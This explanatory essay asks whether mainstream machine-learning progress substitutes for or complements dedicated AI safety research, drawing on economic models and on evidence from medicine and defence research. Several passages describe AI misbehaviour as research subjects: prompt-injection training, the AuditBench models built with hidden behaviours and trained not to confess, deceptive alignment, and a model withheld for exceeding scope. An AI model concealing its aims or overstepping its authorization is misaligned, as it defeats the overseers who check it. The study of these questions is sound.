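# Does mainstream machine learning progress replace dedicated AI safety researchers or make them more valuable?

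## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. Some safety researchers try to prevent the most severe harms that advanced systems might cause, up to a loss of human control. They are a small minority in machine learning, where most researchers work to build products, make a profit or earn academic credit. Yet ordinary machine learning research also produces things that matter for safety, and people who fund or enter the field disagree about whether this makes an additional safety specialist more or less valuable. Another specialist is worth less than the field's small size suggests if ordinary research will solve the same problems anyway, but may be worth more if that research supplies better tools and better models to study.

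### Two cases from 2026

An AI assistant takes instructions from standing policies, the developer of the app it runs in, the person typing, and text it finds online. When these conflict, it has to know which to obey. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a way to train models to do this. Each exercise contains an instruction from a trusted source, such as "Only answer 'Yes' or 'No'", followed by a message from a less trusted source meant to make the model break it. A short program checks whether the reply followed the first instruction, and the model is rewarded if it did.

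On OpenAI's own test of conflicts between developers and users, the trained model's score rose from 0.83 to 0.95. The model also improved outside the training exercises, refusing more unsafe requests when its standing instructions contained a safety policy and more often ignoring malicious commands hidden in the material it was reading. Its general chat quality declined slightly, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

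In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A safety researcher worried about models that disregard their overseers might well have spent a year on this problem, but OpenAI had commercial reasons to solve it anyway, because customers want models that follow instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the next version partly by saying that its documents keep more closely to the customer's templates.

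The second case concerns an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer releases its weights for anyone to download and run (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026). The weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that hold what the model has learned. Meta has released the weights of its Llama models, and in *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used one of these models for a purpose that has little to do with Meta's business. They wanted to know which methods are good at finding bad behaviour that a model conceals, and to test this they needed models whose hidden behaviour they already knew.

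The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or excessive deference to users. They implanted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. They then had an AI investigator examine each model with various tools. The investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58% with the best tool, in which a second AI wrote many varied openings for the model to continue.

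That tool did not need access to the model's internals, so the open weights mainly helped these researchers by letting them build test subjects and publish them for others to practise on.

Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed more than 250 publications on work that needed access to a model's weights and more than 130 on work that used closed models. They sorted the work into eight kinds, and only one, sending prompts and reading the replies, did not require the weights. Retraining a model for a particular purpose and examining its internals mostly did, because companies that sell access to closed models allow only limited versions of either. Researchers who used closed models did almost nothing except prompt them.

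According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), anyone who wants to know how training data shaped a model's behaviour often needs that data, or copies of the model saved partway through training, in addition to open weights.

### Substitutes and complements

*Dedicated safety research* here means technical work that people choose because it may reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. They can do it anywhere, including at leading AI companies such as Anthropic, where several of the researchers who built the 56 test models work. *Outside progress* means advances in mainstream machine learning that people make for products, profit or academic credit rather than for their effect on severe risk.

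Whether work counts as safety research or outside progress depends on why people did it, and their reasons are often mixed. OpenAI presented its instruction training as safety and security work as well as a gain in reliability. That training counts as outside progress to the extent that OpenAI would have done it anyway to meet the needs of its product.

*Marginal value* is the extra safety progress from adding one more dedicated researcher, given everything else people are doing. Outside progress is a *substitute* for dedicated research if it lowers that value and a *complement* if it raises it.

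One kind of work can substitute for another without making it useless. Suppose a model has ten dangerous flaws, and a safety researcher's methods catch half of whatever flaws are present. Working alone, she finds five. If the developer first removes six of the ten in response to customer complaints, she finds two of the remaining four. Together they have dealt with eight flaws, more than either would have alone, so both did useful work. But the developer's work is a substitute for hers because it reduced her contribution from five flaws to two.

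Suppose instead that the developer fixes no flaws but publishes the weights, and that the weights let her catch eight flaws in ten. Her contribution rises from five to eight, so the release is a complement to her work. If the developer did both, she would find only about three flaws, because her better tools would have fewer left to catch. One company can therefore help and displace the same researcher at the same time, and whether her marginal value rises or falls depends only on the sizes of the two effects.

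The example counts all flaws equally, but some real flaws matter more than others, and customers complain about the ones they can see. If the four that survive are hidden and dangerous, finding two of them may be worth more than finding the other six, and a count of flaws would not show this difference.

Mainstream progress can complement safety researchers and still be bad for the world. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, as CBS News explains in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and such models are now strong. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi K3, ranks it behind the best closed models overall but ahead of some of them on certain tasks. A release like that can make safety researchers' time more valuable while adding to the dangers they work to reduce.

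### Why the answer depends on what counts as effort

People choosing careers and foundations choosing grants can rarely measure marginal value, so they often use *neglectedness* instead, meaning how little effort a problem receives. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours explains the reasoning in *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, part of its guide to using a career to do good. People take the easiest opportunities first, so later work achieves less. 80,000 Hours thinks the most likely pattern is logarithmic, with each doubling of effort producing the same amount of progress. Doubling the effort on a problem that gets $1 billion a year costs another $1 billion, while the same progress on a problem that gets $10 billion costs another $10 billion. This leads to the rule that progress is about ten times harder on a problem with ten times the resources.

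In practice, the rule divides by the effort already going into the field. One recruit adds 1% to a field of 100 people and 0.01% to a field of 10,000. 80,000 Hours multiplies this percentage increase by two other factors: *scale* (how much good solving the problem would do) and *solvability* (how much of the problem would be solved by doubling the effort).

How much a new safety researcher adds then depends heavily on who is counted. Suppose 2,000 people do dedicated safety research and outside progress contributes as much as another 6,000 would. If only the dedicated researchers are counted, a recruit adds one part in 2,000. If the outside contribution is counted too, the same recruit adds one part in 8,000, a quarter as much. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* argues that the field is neglected by comparing the few thousand people working on major AI risks with the 3,000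 to 4,000 employees of a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy. The few thousand do not include an engineer who makes an assistant more obedient so that it will sell better.

*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which Robert Wiblin first published for 80,000 Hours in 2016, separates *direct effort* on a problem from *indirect effort*. Direct effort comes from groups consciously working on the problem, and indirect effort comes from groups that help with it while pursuing something else. For example, few institutes try to prevent the underlying causes of ageing, and they spend little. But biomedical research as a whole is enormous, and parts of it answer related questions or develop better methods. 80,000 Hours thinks most of the progress on preventing ageing probably comes from this indirect work.

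80,000 Hours nevertheless counts only direct effort when it scores neglectedness, because indirect effort is hard to measure and its usefulness for the problem is even harder to judge. It accounts for indirect effort in the solvability score, which measures how much of the remaining problem would be solved by doubling *direct* effort. If other people's work already supplies most of the useful effort, doubling the small direct part will not do much, and the problem should get a low solvability score. In the invented case above, 2,000 more dedicated researchers would raise the total from 8,000 to 10,000, an increase of only 25%. 80,000 Hours adds that one could instead count a weighted total of direct and indirect effort, which should give roughly the same answer if the scorer uses it for both neglectedness and solvability.

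The bookkeeping is sound as far as it goes, but it relies on the scorer remembering the second step, and a small headcount is much easier to quote than a reduced solvability score. A deeper problem is that the scorer cannot tell which way to adjust solvability just from knowing that indirect effort is large. 80,000 Hours gives a reason to expect slow progress from extra direct effort, which is that other groups will already have tried many of the promising approaches. In that case indirect effort is a substitute for direct effort, and the score should go down. But its own account of ageing research also mentions better methods, which ought to make each direct researcher *more* productive and so should push the score up.

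Undercounting effort fourfold could decide a close call between two problems, but it could not overturn a ranking in which 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence. On the scale that 80,000 Hours uses, two points stand for a factor of ten, so the undercount moves a score by about 1.2 points. The organization treats a gap of three points or less as a close call, and has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the gap reaches four points, a factor of 100.

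The essay *Against neglectedness* raises two other objections to the rule. It argues that the rule ignores how steeply returns diminish in a particular field, and that it does not fit causes where progress does little good until the work is finished. Some safety problems may be like that, because a mostly finished method for controlling a very capable system might protect nobody.

A *spillover* is a benefit to AI safety from work that people did for another purpose. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has pointed out that most causes get similar help from neighbouring fields. If spillovers tripled the effective effort on every problem, the rule would cut every marginal value to a third and leave the order of causes unchanged. Outside progress is therefore a reason to move AI safety down the list only if safety gets *more* of this help than other causes do. Todd thought the effect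 would be largest for causes that look very small. He suggested that it probably makes AI safety look less neglected relative to climate change, but perhaps not relative to global priorities research, the academic study of which problems matter most.

This argument is right about rankings, but a funder deciding how many safety researchers to train, or whether to spend now or later, still needs to know the absolute level. Todd's test also applies within the field, where some areas get more help than others. In 2020, the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored research areas by how neglected they were, though he described the scores as entirely subjective. He gave 3 out of 10 to robustness, the ability of a system to keep working when conditions change, because technology companies cannot sell products without it. He expected that score to fall to 1 by 2030.

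### Two problems that outside progress may not reach

People who doubt that outside progress will be enough most often point to deceptive alignment and agent foundations.

*Deceptive alignment* means that a model behaves well in training and testing because doing so serves different goals, which it would pursue later. People who would leave safety to the market usually argue that nobody would buy a household robot that might turn on its owner. 80,000 Hours replies that this argument fails if a system hides its aims well enough, because the developer could sell a product that looks safe and useful without having found the fault.

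*Agent foundations* is mathematical and philosophical work on what it means for an agent to have goals, make decisions and reason when it is part of the world it acts on. It draws on decision theory, game theory and the study of reasoners with limited computing power. Critch called the area extremely neglected, scoring its neglect at 8 out of 10, and expected the score to fall only to 7 by 2030. He estimated that the small staff of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute produced about half of the world's progress in it.

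## How outside progress changes the value of one more researcher: the theory

In the simple model below, outside progress always improves safety, but it can raise or lower the value of one more safety researcher. Which it does depends on how fast the returns to effort diminish and how easily outside work can substitute for dedicated work.

### Logarithmic returns

80,000 Hours bases its rule of thumb on logarithmic returns to effort. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that this pattern should hold roughly in any area made up of many one-off problems, such as a research field. If a field has as many problems that take one to ten years of work as problems that take ten to a hundred, and people start with the problems that take the least work, each tenfold increase in effort solves about the same number of additional problems.

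If this law holds, fields whose resources grow by a steady percentage every year should progress at a constant rate. US drug approvals fit this pattern, although Cotton-Barratt accepts that drug research may have slowed for other reasons too. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher inferred the same law in 1978 from the steady pace of first-rate scientific discoveries.

The law is least reliable when a field is very new, when returns may be better than logarithmic, or nearly finished, when they may be worse. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors rises with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. AI safety is a young field, so its returns may also be better than logarithmic, though it is unclear how well a count of contributors measures progress.

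In symbols, logarithmic returns mean that

progress = k ln(E)

where E is the total effective effort, ln is the natural logarithm and k sets how much progress a given percentage increase in effort brings. One more unit of effort adds about k/E.

This means that a tool that raises every safety researcher's output by the same proportion doesn't change the marginal value of a recruit. Suppose 100 people do safety research and a new coding assistant doubles the output of each. A recruit adds one unit of work to 100 before the assistant arrives, and two units to 200 afterwards. Both are increases of 1%, so both produce the same progress.

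If a tool multiplies everyone's output by c, progress becomes k ln(cD) = k ln(c) + k ln(D), where D is the number of researchers. The tool adds a fixed amount, k ln(c), and one more researcher still adds k/D. In the example, the assistant contributes about 0.69k, as much as hiring another 100 people would, but it gives a funder no reason to hire more or fewer people than before.

### Combining dedicated and outside work

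A tool that multiplies everyone's output is only one way for outside progress to help. Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs that covers this case and many others. Let D be dedicated effort, counted in full-time researchers, and let M be outside effort after a *relevance discount*, the fraction by which one marks down an hour of outside work when counting it as safety work. If 10,000 mainstream researchers work on related topics and the discount is 95%, M is 500. Estimates of M are very uncertain, and the formula takes it as given:

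E = (a D^r + (1 − a) M^r)^(1/r)

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on dedicated work. The number r, which can be anything up to 1, sets how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Economists usually report this as the *elasticity of substitution*, which equals 1/(1 − r). A low elasticity means that each input needs the other. Some values of r give familiar results:

- At r = 1, E is just a weighted sum of D and M. A given amount of outside work can always replace a fixed amount of dedicated work, and the elasticity is infinite.
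- As r approaches 0, E approaches D^a × M^(1−a), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form. The elasticity is 1, and outside work multiplies researchers' output as the coding assistant did.
- When r is a large negative number, E is close to whichever of D and M is smaller. The elasticity is near 0, and the scarcer kind of work limits everything.

To find the value of one more dedicated researcher, put this E into the formula for progress, which becomes (k/r) ln(a D^r + (1 − a) M^r), and differentiate with respect to D:

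marginal value = k a D^(r−1) / (a D^r + (1 − a) M^r)

M appears only in the denominator, as M^r. If r is above 0, M^r grows with M, so the marginal value falls and outside progress is a substitute. If r is below 0, M^r shrinks as M grows, so the marginal value rises and outside progress is a complement. At r = 0, M^r equals 1 for any M, and the marginal value is ka/D.

The same expression helps with the bookkeeping problem in 80,000 Hours' scoring. It equals k/D, the value you would get by counting only dedicated researchers, multiplied by the share of a D^r in the total a D^r + (1 − a) M^r. If r = 1 and the two kinds of work have equal weight, 2,000 dedicated researchers and outside work worth 6,000 more give a share of one quarter, as in the previous section's example. If r = 0, the share is always a, however much outside work there is. If r is negative, the share rises as outside work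 grows. So the advice to lower a problem's solvability score when most of the effort on it is indirect is right only if r is above 0.

### A worked example

For illustration, let a = 0.5 and D = 600, and suppose M rises from 500 to 1,000, either because twice as many people do relevant mainstream work or because the same people's work becomes twice as relevant.

| How the two kinds of work combine | Marginal value when M = 500 | Marginal value when M = 1,000 | Change |
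|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (r = 1) | k/1,100 | k/1,600 | −31% |
| Middle case (r = 0) | k/1,200 | k/1,200 | none |
| Complements (r = −1) | k/1,320 | k/960 | +37.5% |

For perfect substitutes, the marginal value simplifies to k/(D + M). For r = −1 it simplifies to k/(D + D²/M), and D²/M falls from 720 to 360 as M doubles.

Total progress rises by about 0.37k for perfect substitutes, 0.35k in the middle case and 0.32k for complements. Because these amounts are similar, showing that mainstream research has done a lot for safety does not show whether it makes safety researchers more or less valuable. That requires comparing what an extra researcher could add before and after the outside advance.

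With logarithmic returns, continued outside progress (growth in M) reduces the marginal value of another researcher towards zero under perfect substitutes. Under complements, it can raise that value, but never above k/D, or k/600 here, because the share in the formula cannot exceed 1.

### When returns are not logarithmic

A more general rule for progress is

progress = k (E^t − 1)/t

where t describes how fast returns diminish. At t = 1 they do not diminish at all. At t = 0.5 progress grows with the square root of effort, and as t approaches 0 the rule becomes logarithmic. If t is negative, progress approaches a ceiling. The marginal value of a dedicated researcher is now

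k a D^(r−1) E^(t−r)

More outside work raises E, and a larger E raises this expression only if t − r is positive. So outside progress is a complement only if r is below t. Repeating the worked example with different rates of diminishing returns gives these changes in marginal value when M doubles:

| Returns to effort | r = 1 | r = 0 | r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root (t = 0.5) | −17% | +19% | +61% |
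| Logarithmic (t = 0) | −31% | none | +37.5% |
| Approaching a ceiling (t = −1) | −53% | −29% | none |

If Wagner-Döbler's square-root pattern applies to AI safety, a tool that helps everyone equally makes the next researcher more valuable. In that case, the effect could also reverse as the field matures. With r = 0.3, for example, the same kind of outside progress would be a complement under square-root returns and a substitute once returns became logarithmic.

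*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* argues that diminishing returns, which the neglectedness rule relies on, may be less common than people usually assume. If safety research had no diminishing returns, any outside work that wasn't a perfect substitute for dedicated work would make dedicated work more valuable.

### What published models assume about r

The closest thing to a measurement of r comes from AI companies' spending on capability research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the same formula to combine computing power with research staff. They inferred how readily one can replace the other from how much more computing companies buy per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to wages. With 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which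 corresponds to an r of about 0.61 and means that computing and staff were good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, because realistic experiments need more computing when those models are larger. The estimate fell to −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make staff and experiments perfect complements. The data are also limited, so they had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training its models.

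Data from the same companies over the same years thus produced opposite results depending on how the researchers counted one input. This problem would be worse for anyone estimating r for safety research, because outside progress could be counted in papers, people, tools or better models. Safety researchers also get much of what they use from mainstream research for free, so no one could infer from prices or purchases how much dedicated work they would give up for more of it.

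Other models of AI research assume a value for the elasticity. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes an elasticity of 1 between computing and scientists, which is the middle case, and then tests whether its results hold if scientists are harder to replace, in which case the best plan might include spending more on them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements, with an elasticity between 0 and 1, and assumes that only humans can do some of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the case where AI agents can help with only parts of the research process. Extra computing for running the agents then loses value unless the supply of human researchers keeps up. If safety research works the same way, the people who do the parts that outside progress cannot do should become more valuable.

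Models of safety also differ in form. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economics paper on rules for slowing AI development, Li Gan (2026) assumes that half of a lab's usual safety learning needs no dedicated computing, for example because the lab learns from studying the models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing that the lab gives to safety. The two halves add together, and each unit of knowledge removes a fixed percentage of the remaining danger. As with the model that had ten flaws, the first half does not change the fraction of the danger that dedicated work removes, but it leaves less danger to remove, so it acts as a substitute for dedicated work.

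By contrast, the model in Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, multiplies the two kinds of work. Companies divide their computing between performance and safety, and the odds that a company avoids a disaster are

s = A X^α p^(−θ)

where X is its computing for safety, p is its system's performance, and A and α set how much safety the computing buys. If θ is positive, better performance makes safety more expensive. If θ is negative, the two go together, as they might for self-driving cars that customers will not buy unless they are safe. Taking logarithms gives ln(s) = ln(A) + α ln(X) − θ ln(p). Safety computing and performance now sit in separate terms, so a 1% increase in safety computing improves the odds by the same percentage whatever the performance. This is the middle case again.

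The result changes if one measures probability instead of odds. The gain in probability from 1% more safety computing is proportional to the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure. That product is 0.09 when success has a 10% chance, 0.21 at 30%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. Extra work therefore matters most when success and failure are about equally likely. If performance gains cut the chance of avoiding disaster from 90% to 70%, they more than double the value of further safety work, but only because they have made disaster more likely.

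Cook and Corlouer (2022) use a similar S-shaped curve in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They built a tool to help funders decide how fast to spend on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The tool uses the constant-elasticity formula to combine a stock of safety research with a stock of influence over AI developers, and the result determines the chance of success. On such a curve, even a perfect substitute can raise the value of dedicated work. If outside help lifts the chance of success from 10% to 30%, funders reach the steep part of the curve, where their own money achieves more. If it lifts the chance from 50% to 90%, they move past the steep part and their money achieves less.

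Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness of their model is that it leaves out research by other people. They say that, to a first approximation, funders can ignore such research if there is little of it, and that if there is a lot, the funders' own spending does not matter. But the second claim holds only if outside research is a good substitute for what they fund. When their tool combines research with influence, the optimal plan depends on how well one can replace the other. If they are perfect substitutes, the optimal plan is to spend almost everything on research, which is cheaper. If they are very poor substitutes, it is to spend heavily on influence, because influence is what the funders lack. Plentiful outside research could likewise make the funders' spending matter more, if the money went to work that outsiders neglect.

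### Several problems that all need solving

Safety may consist of several different problems, and combining all outside work into one number hides this. Suppose a good outcome requires solving two problems. Let p now be the chance that someone solves the first, and q the chance that someone solves the second, given that the first is solved. The chance that both are solved is p × q.

Suppose outside work raises p from 0.5 to 0.9. Each extra percentage point on q then adds 0.9 points to the chance of overall success instead of 0.5, so a researcher who works on q becomes 80% more valuable. But p can now rise by only 10 more points, instead of 50. If q is 0.2, solving the p problem completely would have added 10 points to the chance of success before the outside work, but would add only 2 afterwards. Solving q completely would have added 40 points before and would add 72 afterwards.

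Outside progress on one problem therefore substitutes for dedicated research on that problem and complements research on the other. The complementary effect grows quickly with the number of problems. If there are five, and outside work raises four of them from 0.5 to 0.9 each, a one-point gain on the fifth adds about 0.66 of a point to overall success, up from about 0.06.

A funder should then move people to the problems that outsiders neglect. *When causes multiply*, an essay about how charities should divide their money, reaches a similar conclusion for causes whose benefits multiply. It recommends dividing resources in proportion to how much a 1% increase in each would improve the outcome, and comparing that ideal with the current division. One commenter objected that diminishing returns usually matter far more than multiplication. Even a huge achievement, such as cutting the risk of an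 existential catastrophe from 10% to 9%, would raise the value of other good work by no more than about 1%. That is a good objection to a single funder who hopes that one grant will multiply the value of another, but it has less force here because mainstream machine learning is large enough to change p a lot.

More seriously, the problems may not all need solving. Suppose p and q are the chances that two independent safeguards work, and either would be enough. The chance of success is then 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Each percentage point added to q raises the chance of success by 0.5 points when p is 0.5, but by only 0.1 points when p is 0.9. Much of the disagreement about outside progress is therefore about whether solving the problems it misses is an additional requirement for safety or an alternative route to it. Some people think a commercially trained model could obey every instruction in testing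 and still be deceptive. They are treating a solution to deceptive alignment as an additional requirement, so in their view progress on obedience makes research on deception more valuable.

The effect also depends on whether researchers can switch to other problems. A specialist in one problem may have few of the skills needed for another, so her value can fall even while the average value of safety researchers rises.

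### Quality, order and time

In the model, researchers are interchangeable and all relevant outside work is equally good once discounted. In practice, one very good idea can be worth more than years of ordinary work, and a misleading safety test may do harm. Research also goes out of date. Cook and Corlouer guessed that if AGI does not arrive until 2050, only 1% to 30% of the research on 2022 language models will still be useful.

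The order of discoveries also matters, and the model leaves out timing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to make only moderate progress until the most advanced systems exist, because researchers must work on weaker precursors. He then expects a "safety windfall" lasting weeks or months, when researchers can test the advanced systems and use them in their research. Fast progress might continue for about a year before returns diminish. On this view, mainstream progress strongly complements safety researchers who work once the most advanced systems exist, and complements those who work too early much less.

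These phases are assumptions. Gan shows that the prospect of better tools does not automatically justify waiting. The paper models an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75% risk of catastrophe if nobody slows down. Both numbers are another group's judgements. A regulator can order one 12-month pause for extra safety research and must choose when it starts. If research stays equally productive throughout, an immediate pause is best and cuts the risk by 60 percentage points. An immediate pause is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, because early knowledge protects every later model. Waiting helps noticeably only if productivity triples and half of that early knowledge becomes useless as models advance. The best pause then starts after about nine months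 and cuts the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause.

The most important omission is time, because the same advances that give safety researchers better tools may also lead to dangerous systems sooner. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that if AI begins to accelerate AI research, there may be very little calendar time to respond to new risks.

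As an invented example, suppose that safety researchers have ten years left to work, that a recruit spends the first two training, and that returns to their total work over the period are logarithmic. She contributes eight years of work and an experienced colleague contributes ten, so she is worth 0.8 of a colleague. Now suppose that outside progress makes everyone 50% more productive but cuts the remaining time to six years. The field does less work in total, because six years at the higher rate equal only nine at the old one. The recruit has four useful years out of six, so she is worth about 0.67 of a colleague, about 17% less than before. Only the lost time affects this figure, because the better tools cancel out, as they did with the coding assistant. A year of work from someone already trained becomes two-thirds more valuable, since it is now a sixth of the remaining time instead of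 a tenth.

How much outside progress shortens the time available for safety research is also uncertain. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper about competing labs, doubling the share of computing that goes to capability research from 25% to 50% shortens the dangerous period from 22.1 months to 18. The difference is only about four months because the labs' computing keeps growing either way, so a slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches each stage. Those extra months are useful only if the safety research done in them achieves something. Otherwise, going slower only prolongs people's exposure to models that are already dangerous.

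Some outside advances leave less time for safety research than others. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses Bostrom's older proposal of differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. By that standard, a mainstream advance that makes models easier to inspect is worth more to safety researchers than an equally useful one that also makes models much more capable.

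## Evidence from other sciences on what private research leaves undone

Economists have studied a similar question in medicine and defence for decades. When a government pays for research with a particular aim, companies may respond by doing less research of their own (*crowding out*) or more (*crowding in*).

The formulas in the previous section held outside work fixed when a new dedicated researcher arrived, so they understate her value if her research leads others to do more (crowding in). In the middle case (r = 0), with equal weight on both kinds of work, a 1% increase in dedicated research raises total effective effort by 0.5%. If it also leads companies to do 0.5% more relevant work, total effort rises by another 0.25%, which makes the new researcher 50% more valuable.

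Crowding in is also indirect evidence that two kinds of research are complements. In the model, if dedicated work makes an extra hour of outside work achieve more, then outside work does the same for an extra hour of dedicated work. But companies respond to profit, so their behaviour is evidence of this only where progress is also profitable.

### Whether public research draws companies in

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest single funder of research in the world. Companies patent more in the fields it funds, but that could be because both prefer promising fields. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) got around this problem with a quirk in how the agency awards grants. Committees rank applications within a scientific specialty. Each institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, then funds the applications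 in its disease area in order of rank until its budget runs out. If a research area has six applications close to the cut-off, about three would be expected to succeed. If four do, the area gets extra funding by luck, which has little to do with its promise.

They applied this method to 14,085 research areas, each a combination of disease, specialty and year between 1980 and 2005. They then counted the private patents that cited research similar to the work funded in each area, whether or not those patents drew on NIH work. An extra $10 million in public funding led to about 2.7 more private patents, whereas the total would not have changed if public money had only replaced company money. More than half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for.

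The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.4 patents, and is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Patents are also a poor measure of medical progress, and only about 0.08 of the extra patents per $10 million concerned drugs that had reached late-stage trials or the market. They don't measure effort either. Azoulay and colleagues point out that private patenting could rise while private investment fell, for example if companies hired NIH-trained scientists or learned which projects to avoid.

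Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, measured private spending directly, using data on industries in OECD countries and on individual French firms. Because governments may favour industries that are already doing well, Moretti and colleagues used predicted changes in defence research, which depend more on military needs than on an industry's prospects. The 2019 working paper estimated that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to 5% to 6% more privately funded research. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, put the figure for defence research at 4.3% in its summary of the study. If companies spend twice as much on research as the government does, a 5% increase means about one extra private dollar for each extra public dollar. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries.

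There are two reasons to expect a weaker response in AI safety. First, defence ministries buy what their research produces, so a company may add its own money in the hope of winning a contract. A charity that funds safety research usually offers no such prize. Second, spending can rise without more research getting done. If skilled researchers are scarce, new public money may just push up their pay, a problem that David, Hall and Toole (1999) raised in their survey, *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* This problem could be serious in AI safety, which competes with commercial AI for many of the same people.

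The survey also gives reason not to treat crowding in as a general law. David and colleagues reviewed 35 years of statistical studies and called the findings "ambivalent". About thirty studies leaned towards complementarity, but they did not draw a general conclusion from this because the studies covered different periods, industries and kinds of funding, and few resembled an experiment. In some cases the government paid for projects so likely to be profitable that companies would have financed them anyway. They thought it more useful to find out when public research displaces private research than to calculate an average effect.

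### Why companies avoid slow research

The best evidence on what companies leave undone comes from cancer research. A cancer drug trial usually has to show that patients live longer, so it takes more time when their prognosis is good. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A company funded the trial in patients with advanced cancer, which took 3 years, while the National Cancer Institute funded the trial in patients with early cancer, which took 18 years.

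Drug companies normally apply for a patent when they discover a compound, and a US patent lasts 20 years. A drug that needs t years of trials therefore reaches the market with 20 − t years of protection left. Suppose each year of use is worth a fraction δ of the year before, because people value earlier benefits more and because a better drug may come along. In the simplest version of their model, the share of the drug's total useful life that falls under the patent is

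1 − δ^(20 − t)

If δ is 0.95, for illustration, this share is 58% after a 3-year trial and 10% after an 18-year trial. Longer trials also reduce the benefit to patients, who prefer to have a drug sooner, but they reduce the company's reward faster. Impatient managers widen this gap.

To see whether companies behave this way, Budish and colleagues sorted cancer patients into 201 groups by type and stage and counted the trials open to each group from 1973 to 2011. Groups whose five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant organs, which about 10% of patients survive for five years, and around 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, which about 70% survive. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

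Early cancers might simply offer fewer scientific opportunities, and blood cancers provide a way to check. Doctors can tell from blood counts and bone marrow whether a leukaemia is in remission, and the US drug regulator accepts remission as evidence that a drug works. Remission is a *surrogate endpoint*, a measure that stands in for survival. Blood cancers with better survival did not have fewer trials. Among cancers with poor survival, where a surrogate endpoint would save little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. This makes it less likely that blood cancers attract research simply because they are easier to study.

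But public funders also favor quick results, so this test cannot show that companies are worse. To examine that, Budish and colleagues compared public and private sponsors. A 10-point increase in survival was associated with about 9% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Public agencies sponsored essentially all of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years. All six drugs approved to prevent cancer had relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

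Public research therefore filled only part of the gap, possibly because many public trials test new uses for existing drugs and so stay in areas companies have already explored. Safety researchers who mostly study commercial models could similarly drift towards commercial problems.

The comparison of sponsors is weaker than the rest of the evidence, because about half the trials in the registry had no sponsor listed. The missing data would bias the result if they were more common at some survival rates than at others. The statistician Chris Barker, in *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions*, found systematic differences between this registry and the larger ClinicalTrials.gov, and recommended against using the smaller registry to make policy. Companies may also run trials faster. *Trial Sponsorship and Time to Reporting* found that industry-funded cancer trials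 reported sooner than those run by cooperative groups of hospitals, whether or not they used surrogate endpoints. This difference in speed could help explain why private trials are shorter, but not why their number falls faster as survival improves.

*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a study of cancer trials and poor countries, presents its data as contradicting Budish and colleagues' finding that cancers with better survival get fewer trials. It found that companies mainly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and patients with three of these live a long time. Even at stage III, five-year survival is about 72% for breast cancer, 99% for prostate and 89% for colorectal. But these cancers are common and have large markets, and when Budish and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients, the link between better survival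 and fewer trials became stronger. Companies can pursue a large market and still avoid the slowest trials within it.

### Patients in poor countries

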